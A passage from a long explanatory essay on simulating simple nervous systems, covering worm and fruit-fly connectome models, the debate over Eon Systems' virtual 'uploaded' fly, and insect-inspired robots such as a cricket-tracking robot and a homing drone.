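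In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded from moving worms and found that when a worm's state changes, some neurons change which aspects of behaviour their activity reflects. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* describes later work from the same laboratory, which traced the coordination of brain activity during navigation by smell to a neuromodulator called tyramine.

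Individual worms also differ. The 2009 study of the network's structure found that connections were more than 75 per cent reproducible from worm to worm. Zanichelli and colleagues cite later research in which as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections differed between worms of the same age and sex. Nobody yet knows how much the variable connections matter to a simulation. The worm could do without them, or they could partly explain why some worms roam more than others. Experience adds further differences. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that a worm can learn within a one-minute trial, so a map averaged over many trials may blur the changes that produce a new behaviour.

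### Several sets of numbers, one behaviour

Modellers might hope to work backwards from a worm's activity to the missing numbers. The two-neuron example shows why this can fail. Its equations combine into a single rule for A:

A two steps from now = 2*k* × (A one step from now) − (*k*² − *pq*) × (A now)

The strengths *p* and *q* appear only as a product. With *k* = 0.6, synapses of 0.8 and −0.8 therefore make A behave exactly as synapses of 1.6 and −0.4 would, because both products are −0.64. Recording A alone cannot show which pair is right, however long the recording. Recording B might not help either. B's swings are twice as large with the second pair, but researchers usually observe neurons through a fluorescent dye or protein whose brightness does not translate simply into a level of activity. Stimulating B works better, because the same jolt lowers A at the next step by 0.8 with the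 first pair and by 0.4 with the second.

*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, a 2004 paper by Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder, showed that the problem is severe in a realistic model of a real circuit. The stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters, produces the pyloric rhythm, in which groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. Prinz and her colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the pyloric circuit, with different membrane properties and synaptic strengths. Versions with widely different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

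If many settings produce the right rhythm, neither a crab nor a simulation built only to produce that rhythm needs one exact combination. But a modeller who finds a combination that works has little reason to think it is the one the animal uses. For this reason, *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) argues that more data alone will not remove the ambiguity, and that researchers should judge models by how well they predict the effects of interventions not used to fit them.

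### Measuring how neurons affect one another

Randi and colleagues made such interventions across most of the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow when active. They then held each worm still and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others, for up to 40 minutes in each of 113 worms. Their paper, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), covers 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head.

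Only about 6 per cent of the pairs passed a strict test for a reliable response. Most passed neither this test nor a separate one for the absence of an effect, so pairs that failed the first test may still be connected. This was partly because the responses varied so much. The same stimulation did not always produce a response, and when it did, the response could differ in size, timing and even direction.

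The researchers compared these measurements with a simulation based on the connectome. The simulation used synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to estimate whether it was likely to excite or inhibit. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, and pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to do so. But overall, the measured signals differed from the predictions based on anatomy. Some travelled quickly between neurons with no direct connection. Many of these signals depended on the release of neuropeptides and weakened in mutant worms that could not release them normally. The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did.

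Later work from the same laboratory found the connectome more useful than this result suggested. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and Jonathan Pillow used the connectome only to decide which neurons in their model could influence each other directly. They fitted the strengths of those influences to the stimulation recordings, then tested the model on recordings from other worms. Responses vary between worms, which limits how well any model of the average worm can predict them. The model reached 92 per cent of that limit. It also accounted for responses between unconnected neurons, by passing signals through intermediate neurons. Versions with a scrambled connectome did far worse, and allowing extra connections brought no improvement.

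So the wiring does constrain how signals flow, but a map of it is much less useful without measurements of how living neurons respond. Another study by Leifer's group, which The Transmitter reports, helps explain why models based on the map alone had struggled. Clusters of neurons that share many physical connections mostly do not match the clusters that respond together, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. The neurons with the most connections are also mostly not the ones with the most measured influence.

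The 92 per cent figure has its own limits. The recordings came from worms that could not move, and the model predicts neural responses, not behaviour. Creamer also warns that variation between animals could hide some of the signalling that bypasses synapses. The model might need different connection strengths for a hungry worm, or for one that has just learned to avoid a smell, and nobody has yet shown that one model can handle such changes.

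### Computing power is not the limit

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 300,000 to 4 million arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), depending on the level of detail, and up to 30 kilobytes of memory. At the upper figures, simulating the worm's 302 neurons would take about 1.2 billion FLOP/s and 9 megabytes. If each worm neuron needed a thousand times as much computation and memory, the totals would be 1.2 trillion FLOP/s and 9 gigabytes. A good gaming graphics card has enough memory for that and can perform tens of trillions of operations per second.

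Simulating a nervous system faster achieves little without the right values for its neurons and connections. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) ran all 302 neurons of an OpenWorm network on a single Intel research chip. The chip simulated 0.3 seconds of neural activity in 0.026 seconds, more than eleven times faster than real time, while standard software on a small, low-power computer took 31 seconds. The model used point neurons, which have no shape and fire when their input passes a threshold, and it set the strength of the link between two neurons to the number of connections between them. When the researchers stimulated two touch neurons near the tail, only 18 of the 302 neurons showed any activity, and only the two stimulated neurons fired.

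### Data, effort or complexity

Skuhersky says the projects of the early 2010s stalled for lack of data, because the tools to observe a whole nervous system at work either didn't exist or weren't ready. The dates support him. Bright, sensitive indicators of neural activity appeared between 2013 and 2015, in 2021 researchers gained a method of colouring neurons to identify them in recordings, and the signal atlas came a year or two later. Even a rich sponsor could not have bought these measurements in 2011. The European Union did commit about €1 billion in 2013 to the Human Brain Project, which promised to simulate a human brain and fell far short.

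The data are still limited. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, an essay in The Transmitter that favours a whole-worm model, says that maps of wiring, gene activity and neural activity are hard to combine because they come from different worms. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 attempt by Quilee Simeon and others to estimate how much more data modellers need. Simeon's team trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity about 20 time steps ahead, or some 14 seconds. In the type of network that improved most steadily, each doubling of the data divided the error by 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting 180 steps ahead, or about two minutes, would require recordings from around 8,400 worms.

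Judging by that number, a lack of effort seems to be a large part of the explanation today. One of the automated setups that Haspel and colleagues envisage would get through 8,400 worms in about two months. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation for any animal, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in overlapping fields. They know of no organisation set up to reproduce the worm's nervous system as a single, coordinated engineering project. Larson called for one in 2021, after a decade of leading OpenWorm. Individual laboratories win grants and publish papers by answering narrower questions, so they have little reason to spend years measuring every neuron in the same way.

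The most pessimistic explanation is that no feasible amount of data would be enough. Kording and colleagues take this possibility seriously even though they want to build such models. A dead, sliced worm may not preserve traces of its recent activity or its chemical state. Each living worm's nervous system may also work in its own way, as the crab simulations suggest, and may keep changing. But Creamer's model is evidence against the strong form of this view, at least for brief responses in worms that are held still. Using one set of connection strengths learned from some worms, it predicted the responses of others nearly as well as those responses could be predicted. The evidence is much weaker for learning, hunger and a freely moving body, which may still prove too complex to model.

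Missing data therefore seems the best explanation for the failures before about 2020, and lack of effort seems a good explanation for why so much of the data is still missing. Larger datasets would test this. *Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data* already pools recordings from about 900 worms, roughly three times as many as in the 2024 study. If the trend Simeon found holds and the added recordings are equally good, the error should fall by about half. Steady improvement at that rate would favour the missing-data explanation. If the error stopped falling while predictions were still much less accurate than the worms' own reproducibility allows, complexity would become the better explanation, unless adding molecular detail or more kinds of intervention restarted progress.

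No one can tell whether the main obstacle is a lack of effort or the worm's complexity until someone makes a serious attempt. A well-funded team could stimulate and silence every neuron in thousands of worms, fed and hungry, trained and untrained, and publish a model's predictions before testing them with new interventions. If the model passed using existing methods, that would show the main obstacle had been a lack of people and money. A failure would be more informative than any so far, because earlier projects ran out of data or people long before they could test whether the worm was too complex.

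## How far have models of the fruit fly's brain got?

The fruit fly's brain has in some ways been easier to model than the worm, even though it has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm's whole body. Since 2024, a very crude model of the fly's brain has correctly predicted the results of experiments that nobody had yet done. The same model later became part of a virtual insect that a startup announced as an "uploaded" fly. There is much less evidence for that much bigger claim.

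### From a wiring diagram to a running model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, started from the connectome of a female fly's brain that Dorkenwald and colleagues describe. They simulated 127,400 neurons, all those that proofreaders had checked in the version they used. Each one is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest kinds of point neuron. Its state is a voltage *v* across its membrane, and two equations describe how that voltage changes:

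τₘ × d*v*/d*t* = (*v*₀ − *v*) + *g*

τₛ × d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

Here *v*₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV), and *g* is the input the neuron is currently receiving. The first equation moves the voltage towards *v*₀ + *g*, so without input it leaks back to rest, with a time constant τₘ of 20 milliseconds (ms). The second makes the input itself die away, with a time constant τₛ of 5 ms. If *v* rises above −45 mV, the neuron fires a spike, its voltage returns to −52 mV, and it ignores further input for 2.2 ms. The spike takes 1.8 ms to reach the neurons downstream, where it changes *g*:

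change in *g* = *s* × *n* × 0.275 mV

The number of synapses between the two neurons is *n*, and *s* is +1 if the sending neuron excites and −1 if it inhibits.

Suppose a neuron at rest receives one spike through 100 synapses, which raises its *g* by 27.5 mV. Its *v* then rises by at most 16 per cent of that, or 4.3 mV, about 9 ms later. The neuron needs a rise of 7 mV to fire, so it stays silent. Two such spikes arriving together would raise *v* by 8.7 mV, which is enough to make the neuron fire. If an inhibitory spike through 50 synapses arrives at the same moment as those two, *v* rises by only 6.5 mV and the neuron stays silent. The whole model consists of this arithmetic, repeated across 127,400 neurons. One processor thread takes about five minutes to simulate one second of activity.

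The synapse counts come from the connectome, and the signs come from software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter from the microscope images. Shiu and his co-workers took the voltages and time constants from earlier recordings and models, and used the same values for every neuron. They chose only the 0.275 mV themselves, setting it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron involved in feeding fired at roughly 80 per cent of its maximum rate. It is surprising that such a model predicts anything, given how much a circuit's behaviour can depend on numbers that a connectome lacks.

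### What the model got right about feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a jointed mouthpart. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The researchers had calibrated the intact model on this response, so its success is partly built in, but they had not calibrated it on any of the neurons between the sugar-sensing neurons and MN9.

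Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the extension. In the model all ten responded to sugar, and eight could make MN9 fire on their own. The model was worse at identifying the types that the fly needs for the extension. Experiments had found five of these, but only three of them cut MN9's firing by more than 20 per cent when silenced in the model.

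The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. The researchers bred flies in which light activated one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis's largest segment moved.

| | Flies moved the segment | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted none | 4 types | 91 types |

The model's results also contradicted biologists' suggestion that Ir94e neurons, a class of taste neurons that respond to weak salt, attract the fly. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though too weakly to cancel a strong sugar signal. Real flies behaved the same way. Activating their Ir94e neurons with light made them less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but did not stop them responding to one twenty times as strong. Activating bitter-sensing neurons suppressed the response to both solutions.

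Two groups of neurons that sense movement of the antennae can each make a fly groom them. Both groups connect directly to a relay neuron called aBN1, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly activated aBN1, and recordings from living flies showed the same. Someone reading the wiring diagram would probably have expected both groups to activate it. The second group also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit aBN1, and silencing those three in the model allowed the second group to activate it. The researchers had not yet tried that in a fly.

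ForkLog, a news site, puts the model's accuracy at about 95 per cent, while other press reports give 91. The paper's overall figure is 91 per cent, the share of 164 tested predictions that agreed with experiment. The 95 probably comes from the 106-type test alone, where the model got 101 right. But activating most of those types caused no movement, so a model that predicted "no movement" every time would have scored 92 out of 106, or 87 per cent. Without that test, Shiu and colleagues put the accuracy at 84 per cent. None of these figures measures how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces, because nearly all the predictions concern which neurons in two short circuits respond to a stimulus or affect the response.

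Some of the errors come from things a connectome leaves out. A neuron type called Phantom triggers the extension in real flies but not in the model. Phantom is inhibitory, and the researchers suspect that it suppresses another inhibitory neuron that normally prevents the response. In the model, no neuron fires until something stimulates it, so Phantom has no activity to suppress. Another type, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, which the model omits. When the researchers disrupted a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies' response fell as if Usnea had been silenced.

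The model's accuracy depends more on whether each connection excites or inhibits than on its exact strength. When the researchers raised or lowered the strength of every synapse by 30 per cent, and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell only to 88 or 85 per cent. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, but the model assumes that it always inhibits. When the researchers assumed instead that it excites, bitter tastes stopped suppressing the feeding response, and the rate of false alarms in the 106-type test rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

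### Vision and walking

Models of the fly's visual system have needed more fitting. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and others modelled 64 types of cell in that system, using connections from the connectome and machine learning to set the parameters that the connectome doesn't provide. Shiu and colleagues count 734 such parameters, compared with one in their own model. Once the visual model had learned to detect motion in video, its simulated neurons responded much like the corresponding neurons in real flies.

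Walking depends on the ventral nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, and even a headless fly can walk. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) describes how John Tuthill, Bing Brunton and their colleagues simulated the cord's connectome. They didn't know the properties of its neurons, so they tried many plausible sets of values. In a large majority of the simulations, stimulating the right descending neuron (one that carries signals from the brain to the cord) made leg motor neurons oscillate. The strongest rhythm came from stimulating DNg100, which biologists already knew makes flies walk forward. The team then removed simulated neurons until the rhythm stopped, and found that a loop of just three could sustain it.

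The model also identified a second descending neuron, DNb08, and stimulating it in living flies produced rhythmic leg-waving. But the simulated legs showed no coordination between left and right. An independent team traced the wiring instead of simulating it, and found a five-neuron circuit that shares only one neuron with the three-neuron loop. So the simulation seems to have found part of the walking circuit, but nobody yet knows how much of it.

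### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself and then eats, beside an animation of neural activity. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, reported "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). That number matches the score of the 2024 brain model, which had no body.

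The company's technical account, published two days later, is much more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes an embodied model, meaning one whose simulated brain drives a body and receives sensory signals from it. The model joins the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, a published physics simulation of a fly's body, and the two exchange signals every 15 ms. Virtual dust on the antennae, for example, activates the brain model's antennal neurons. Software then converts the activity of a few of the brain's output neurons into commands such as "turn", "walk faster" or "groom". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies' movements, carry out the commands.

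The nerve cord is missing, so the brain model doesn't coordinate the fly's six legs. Eon's developers chose largely by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The post also concedes that the activity in the visual system is "somewhat 'decorative'", because it has little influence on what the fly does, and that hunger, learning and other internal changes are mostly absent. It compares the chosen neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let you predict a lot about the car without modelling its engine. The comparison is fair, but controlling a body through these neurons isn't the same as reproducing the brain's inner workings.

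The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) objects that such a body hides the brain model's mistakes. If the controllers can already produce walking, even a badly timed signal results in a step. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, also suspects that the virtual world offers only one sensible action at each moment. It wants modellers to check the activity of the simulated neurons against that of real ones, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. Some of Eon's own advisers were also unhappy. One of them, Kenneth Hayworth, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had advised the company not to declare an upload without very good evidence.

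The easiest way to settle the argument would be to replace the connectome with something else and see whether the fly still behaves well. A short program could tell the body to groom when dusty, eat when it tastes sugar and otherwise head for the food. If that program or a scrambled connectome produced much the same video, the video would not be evidence for the brain model. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might have done as well, and that nobody can tell because Eon has not published the details. Shiu partly agrees that "upload" was the wrong word. He told the magazine that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

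### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton's group released its digital sphinx, the fly body with a worm's connectome for a brain. The group had begun the project the previous December and hurried to finish it as a reply to Eon. It chose an absurd mismatch on purpose. A fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total.

The researchers wired the body's sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, so a signal about a leg might reach a neuron for smell. The decoder turned the worm's output into leg movements, and its training rewarded it for matching the joint movements of real walking flies. It learned to match them very accurately, including the timing of one leg relative to another.

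The trick works partly because walking is repetitive. Each step sends a cycle of signals through the random wiring, so the activity of the worm's neurons also rises and falls in a cycle. From this activity, the decoder can estimate roughly where the legs are in the step and what force should come next. The activity doesn't need to represent anything in particular, as long as different moments in the step produce different patterns.

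The journal eLife published the preprint with reviews. The reviewers noted that Brunton and colleagues had not tested their suggestion that a random network would do as well as the worm's. Two reviewers thought that the worm's wiring might contribute some genuine rhythm, since worms also move in waves, and one of them doubted that the method would work as easily for something like visual navigation. These reasonable objections limit how far the sphinx's lesson extends beyond walking. But lifelike walking still isn't evidence of a faithful brain model, because here it was produced with a model of a worm's brain.

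Another reviewer asked how the researchers would have discovered that the model was meaningless if they had used a fly's connectome and wired the senses correctly. They would have had to silence a particular neuron in both the model and a living fly and see whether the same thing went wrong, as Shiu and colleagues did for feeding, because watching the model walk would not have revealed the problem. As a second check, they could have scrambled the connectome to see how much of the performance came from the wiring and how much from the decoder.

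### Connectomes that play video games

On 3 September 2026, researchers led by the Janelia Research Campus published the connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, according to Google Research, which helped to make it. Within days, hobbyists had connected it to video games. Gizmodo (2026) describes versions for Doom, Minecraft and Super Mario 64. In the Super Mario 64 version, Mario jumps about and keeps bumping into walls. Another simulated fly struck the poses of "Y.M.C.A." in response to four musical tones.

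Nearly all of these demonstrations have the sphinx's problem. Somebody has to decide which neurons receive the picture and which control the buttons, and a flexible enough program at either end can learn the game by itself. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) looked for the source code behind the demonstrations and concluded that most of those he could find don't complete the loop from sensation to movement. The fly in Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music, had trained heavily on one track, couldn't play others and hardly used what it saw. In other projects, a trained program sat on top of the connectome, or training altered the connectome itself. Mineault calls the connectome "beside the point" in these projects.

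The Doom project has a more biological design. According to its developer's account in Gizmodo, damage to the player stimulates two dopamine neurons as a punishment. Real flies use dopamine to learn what to avoid. It would be interesting if the simulated fly improved at Doom and one with scrambled wiring did not, but a video of a single fly playing can't show this.

### An untrained connectome that finds its food

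A month later, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Santa Cruz, published *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, which did include a scrambled version of its model for comparison. They simulated 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, using the equations and parameter values of the 2024 brain model without any training. They then connected the network to the NeuroMechFly body and let the simulated fly look for food.

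Twenty simulated flies, each with different random input, walked through nine arenas containing 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls. To make the rewired version, the researchers gave every neuron random partners but kept its number of connections and whether it excited or inhibited other neurons. For another version, they disabled the mushroom body, the region where flies learn about smells. They also recorded the leg commands from successful runs, turned the fly 30 degrees from its starting direction, and replayed the commands with its senses disconnected.

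| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired connections | 18% |
| Mushroom body disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Recorded commands, senses off | 2% |

Unlike the sphinx, this fly has no trained decoder that could learn to produce the walking itself, and scrambling the wiring ruins its performance. That makes it the strongest result so far for the view that a connectome alone can support behaviour. But two hand-written rules joined the brain to the body, so the strength of the result depends on what the connectome itself was doing.

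One rule converts smells and looming objects into activity in the sensory neurons. The other converts the activity of the leg motor neurons into the size of the steps, and it also steers. The software steers towards food by comparing the smell on the fly's left with the smell on its right, without using any neurons. The network contributes a single number to the steering, which Minnick and colleagues call the valence. It is the activity of the mushroom body's output neurons that promote approach, minus the activity of those that promote avoidance, on a scale the researchers set from the intact network. A positive valence turns the fly towards the smell and a negative one turns it away.

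The intact network produced a valence of 1.41 and the rewired one only 0.11. In a simpler arena with three sources, the researchers fixed the valence at 1.44 whatever the neurons did. Flies without a working mushroom body then reached all three sources, having reached none before, and the average for rewired flies rose from 0.10 sources to 2.55. For this task, then, one constant can replace 4,608 neurons. The gap between 95 and 18 per cent shows that the real wiring carries a smell signal through several layers of neurons to the right outputs and that random wiring mostly fails to, but it doesn't show that the network can work out where a smell is coming from.

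The 2 per cent result is weaker evidence about the wiring. Leg commands that work from one starting direction will usually fail when the fly starts facing another way, no matter what produced the commands. The replay shows that the virtual fly steers by its senses instead of following a fixed path, but a simple robot that turned towards the stronger smell would do the same.

### Where the untrained network fails

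Before putting the network in a body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew from experiments. They wrote down the criteria for success in advance. A signal had to reach its target, disappear when they rewired the network, and meet a criterion based on the animal's behaviour. Seven pathways passed outright, including those for sugar and bitter tastes, detecting a looming object, and grooming. Four failed. The other four worked only with extra help, produced the wrong effect, or drove the legs in a way the researchers could not interpret.

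A pathway's success depended mostly on its share of the target's input. Pathways onto single identified neurons could drive them if they supplied at least about 2 per cent of the target's synapses, and failed if they supplied about 0.02 per cent. One reason for the exceptions is that the connectome doesn't record electrical junctions between neurons. In the model, a looming object activates the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's emergency take-off, but the signal stops there. In the animal, the signal passes to the next motor neuron partly through an electrical junction, and the connectome records only the 13 chemical synapses beside it. When the researchers added a connection by hand on each side, equivalent to 104 synapses, the signal got through.

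The model got steering backwards. A descending neuron called DNa02 turns a real fly towards the neuron's own side by shortening the strides of the legs on that side. In the model, it increased those legs' activity, which would turn the body the other way. This happened because a neuron cannot reduce activity that is already zero, which is also why the 2024 model failed on Phantom. When the researchers gave every neuron a little random background input, DNa02 did suppress the legs on its own side, though the effect just missed their threshold. DNa02 and another steering pathway still count among the seven that passed, because the criterion required only more activity on the neuron's own side. If it had also required the correct direction of turn, five would have passed.

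The model failed in a different way on smell. In a real fly, 5 to 10 per cent of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells respond to a given odour, which helps to keep the patterns for different odours distinct. In the model, 68 per cent responded to either of two test odours, and the most active cells were almost the same for both. Once started, the activity continued without any odour. The excess came largely from one class of excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe, an earlier stage of smell processing. The researchers had to reduce the strength of these neurons' output synapses to 0.15 of its original value to bring the share down to about 6 per cent. Two cells that inhibit the Kenyon cells in the animal also contributed, because the software had predicted the wrong transmitter for them and they excited the Kenyon cells in the model. Correcting only those two cells reduced the share from 68 to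 42 per cent, still well above the real fly's.

The simulated flies learned to associate a smell with punishment only with the rescaled synapses. Minnick and colleagues paired the smell with a simulated punishment signal that weakened some of the synapses from the Kenyon cells, as dopamine does in real flies. Without rescaling, all 20 simulated flies reached the source of the smell before training and none did afterwards, but punishment without the smell had the same effect, so they had not learned to associate the two. With rescaling, flies that received the punishment alone still reached the source, while those that received it with the smell avoided the source. This result also depended on how the researchers read the valence. When they added up the activity of all the output neurons, 19 of 20 trained flies still approached the smell.

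### What the models reproduce

Fly models now reproduce several short pathways from sensation to movement, at the level of point neurons and chemical synapses. For feeding and part of grooming, they also predict the effects of activating or silencing particular neurons. They are therefore partial emulations of those circuits, since they match some of the internal causes as well as the output. Each virtual fly that walks in a simulated world still depends on rules or controllers that people wrote or trained for important parts of its behavior. Nobody has yet produced normal walking by running an untrained model all the way from a fly's senses to its muscles.

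Models of the fly's brain now fall short mainly in physiology rather than in the number of neurons. The 2024 model includes 91 per cent of the neurons in the finished brain map, whereas BAAIWorm includes 45 per cent of the worm's neurons. The fly models leave out electrical junctions, neuromodulators and the brain activity that occurs without any stimulus, and they treat all neurons as if they worked the same way. They barely cover how a fly's behaviour changes with hunger or over a day. More wiring diagrams of the same kind won't supply much of this missing information, since the microscope images behind the 2024 model don't show electrical junctions.

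The fly has some advantages over the worm. Most worm neurons don't produce spikes, whereas the fly's feeding circuit can be modelled tolerably well as a network of simple spiking units. Fly geneticists can also switch on one type of neuron at a time in a living animal, which lets them test dozens of a model's predictions. Mineault adds that flies' brains are very alike, and that they rely on wiring for much of what the mammalian cortex does through learning. These advantages may not carry over to a mouse. But fly modellers got this far before anyone had finished modelling the worm, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to the order in which nervous systems will be successfully modelled.

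## Can machines match simple animals without copying them?

A machine can do what an animal does without anything like the animal's neurons. Roboticists have tried this with insects for forty years, usually by borrowing an insect's method for one task and ignoring the rest of its nervous system. They have had much more success than the worm modellers, though they chose an easier problem.

### Robots built on insect principles

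Many mobile robots of the early 1980s built an internal map of the room, planned a route across it and followed the plan. They were slow and coped badly with anything that moved. In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, published a design without the map. His controller has layers that run at the same time, each connecting sensors to motors by a short path. The bottom layer steers the robot away from nearby objects, the next makes it wander, and the one above that sends it towards distant places. A higher layer can override a lower one, but if the higher layer breaks down, the robot still avoids nearby objects. Brooks thought engineers should start with such abilities partly because evolution had taken far longer to produce them than to produce reasoning.

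His group's Genghis, a six-legged robot from 1989, used 57 small programs of this kind and no central controller. It walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat, but did little else.

In the early 1990s Barbara Webb, then at the University of Edinburgh, used a robot to test an idea about how female crickets find males. A female cricket walks towards the song of a male of her own species and ignores most other sounds. The robot had no separate steps for recognising the song and locating it. A cricket's ears are on her front legs, and an air-filled tube connects them, so sound reaches each eardrum from outside and, slightly later, through the tube from the other side. At the pitch of the male's song, the delay makes the eardrum nearer to him vibrate more strongly. At many other pitches the difference is much weaker. Webb reproduced the delay electronically and made the robot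 turn towards whichever side responded first. The response needed a short silence before it could start again, so only a song with the right rhythm gave a steady signal to turn. The robot found the loudspeaker playing the test song, and a later version approached recordings of real crickets.

The robot needed so little computing because its ears did much of the work. Somebody who copied only the cricket's connectome would miss this.

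### Getting home by adding up steps

Desert ants search for food along winding paths and then run almost straight back to a nest entrance they cannot see. They do this by path integration, keeping a running total of every step and its direction, then reversing it to get home.

Suppose an ant walks 60 m east, 40 m north and then 30 m west. Write each stretch as a pair of numbers, metres east and metres north:

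(60, 0) + (0, 40) + (−30, 0) = (30, 40)

The ant is now 30 m east and 40 m north of the nest. Reversing the signs gives the way home, 30 m west and 40 m south, a straight run of √(30² + 40²) = 50 m. The ant has walked 130 m, but it only has to remember and update two numbers. If an experimenter picks up an ant that is about to run home and puts it down somewhere else, it runs the same distance in the same direction and then searches for the nest in the wrong place.

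Errors build up in path integration, especially errors in direction. If an animal walks in a straight line without a compass, and its sense of direction slips by a random half a degree every metre, each slip throws off all the metres that follow. After *n* metres, its typical sideways error is about *s* × *n*^1.5 ÷ √3, where *s* is the slip per metre in radians (0.0087 for half a degree). An animal with a compass can tolerate much larger errors, because each misreading affects only one metre. If it misreads the compass by a random 5 degrees every metre, its typical sideways error is *s* × √*n*, where *s* is now the misreading in radians (0.087 for 5 degrees).

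| Distance walked | Typical error without a compass (slips of 0.5°) | Typical error with a compass (misreadings of 5°) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 0.6 m | 0.4 m |
| 100 m | 5 m | 0.9 m |
| 400 m | 40 m | 1.7 m |

When an animal estimates its position from its own movements, walking four times as far multiplies the error by eight without a compass, but only by two with one. Ants and bees use the sun and the polarised light of the sky as a compass. Their errors still never shrink, and a nest entrance may be only a few centimetres wide, so they also remember what the nest's surroundings look like.

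### A drone that learns its way home

Honeybees make short learning flights around the hive before they first leave to forage. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes Bee-Nav, which gives a small drone the same routine. The drone flies near home and takes pictures in all directions, while path integration keeps track of where home is. A small neural network then learns to estimate the distance and direction home from a picture. It needs no GPS, because path integration provides the distances and directions it learns from.

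After that the drone can fly off, turn round and head straight back by path integration. When it should be home, it switches to the network and follows the network's estimates the rest of the way. The estimates can be fairly poor, because the drone will generally get there as long as each one points less than 90 degrees away from the right direction. Earlier robots had used both methods, but the builders of Sahabot 2, which navigated in the desert about 25 years ago, tested them in separate experiments.

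The drone has to learn an area large enough to allow for errors in its path integration. In a simulation of 1,000 flights with the real drone's errors, 99 per cent of the returns fell within a circle covering 3.84 per cent of the total flight area. With the errors of a more accurate method that includes a compass, the circle needed to cover only 0.24 per cent. Ou and his co-workers also used rough estimates of insects' accuracy, and got 3.4 per cent for honeybees and 7.6 per cent for desert ants. By this measure, the drone keeps track of its position about as well as these insects do.

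In the real world, the network guided the drone to within half a metre of home in all 48 flights in an arena 10 m square. The whole routine also worked in all 17 flights of 30 to 110 m, indoors and outdoors. At a large open test site, it worked on four of five flights of 200 m or more in light wind and two of four in strong wind, when gusts tilted the camera. On one flight the drone travelled 600 m on the way out and returned along an almost straight 150 m path. These are small numbers of flights, and the open site had so few landmarks that the researchers put some objects on the ground. They also trained the network mostly on a laptop between flights, although training on board the drone worked in the small arena.

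The networks occupy 3.4 or 42.3 kilobytes, and even the larger is about a thousandth of the memory a detailed map would need. They run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer that draws several watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and if a honeybee's neurons each use as much power as a person's, the bee's brain needs about 0.2 milliwatts, less than a ten-thousandth of what the Pi draws. Much of that gap comes from the choice of computer, since Ou and colleagues think the networks could run on the sort of tiny chip that controls a household appliance.

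Bees still do much more with their navigation than the drone does. They travel several kilometres, whereas the drone has learned only one place and cannot yet recognise its charging station or land on it precisely. A bee also has to bring back nectar for its trip to succeed, while the drone has nothing to look for.

### Tests borrowed from animal psychology

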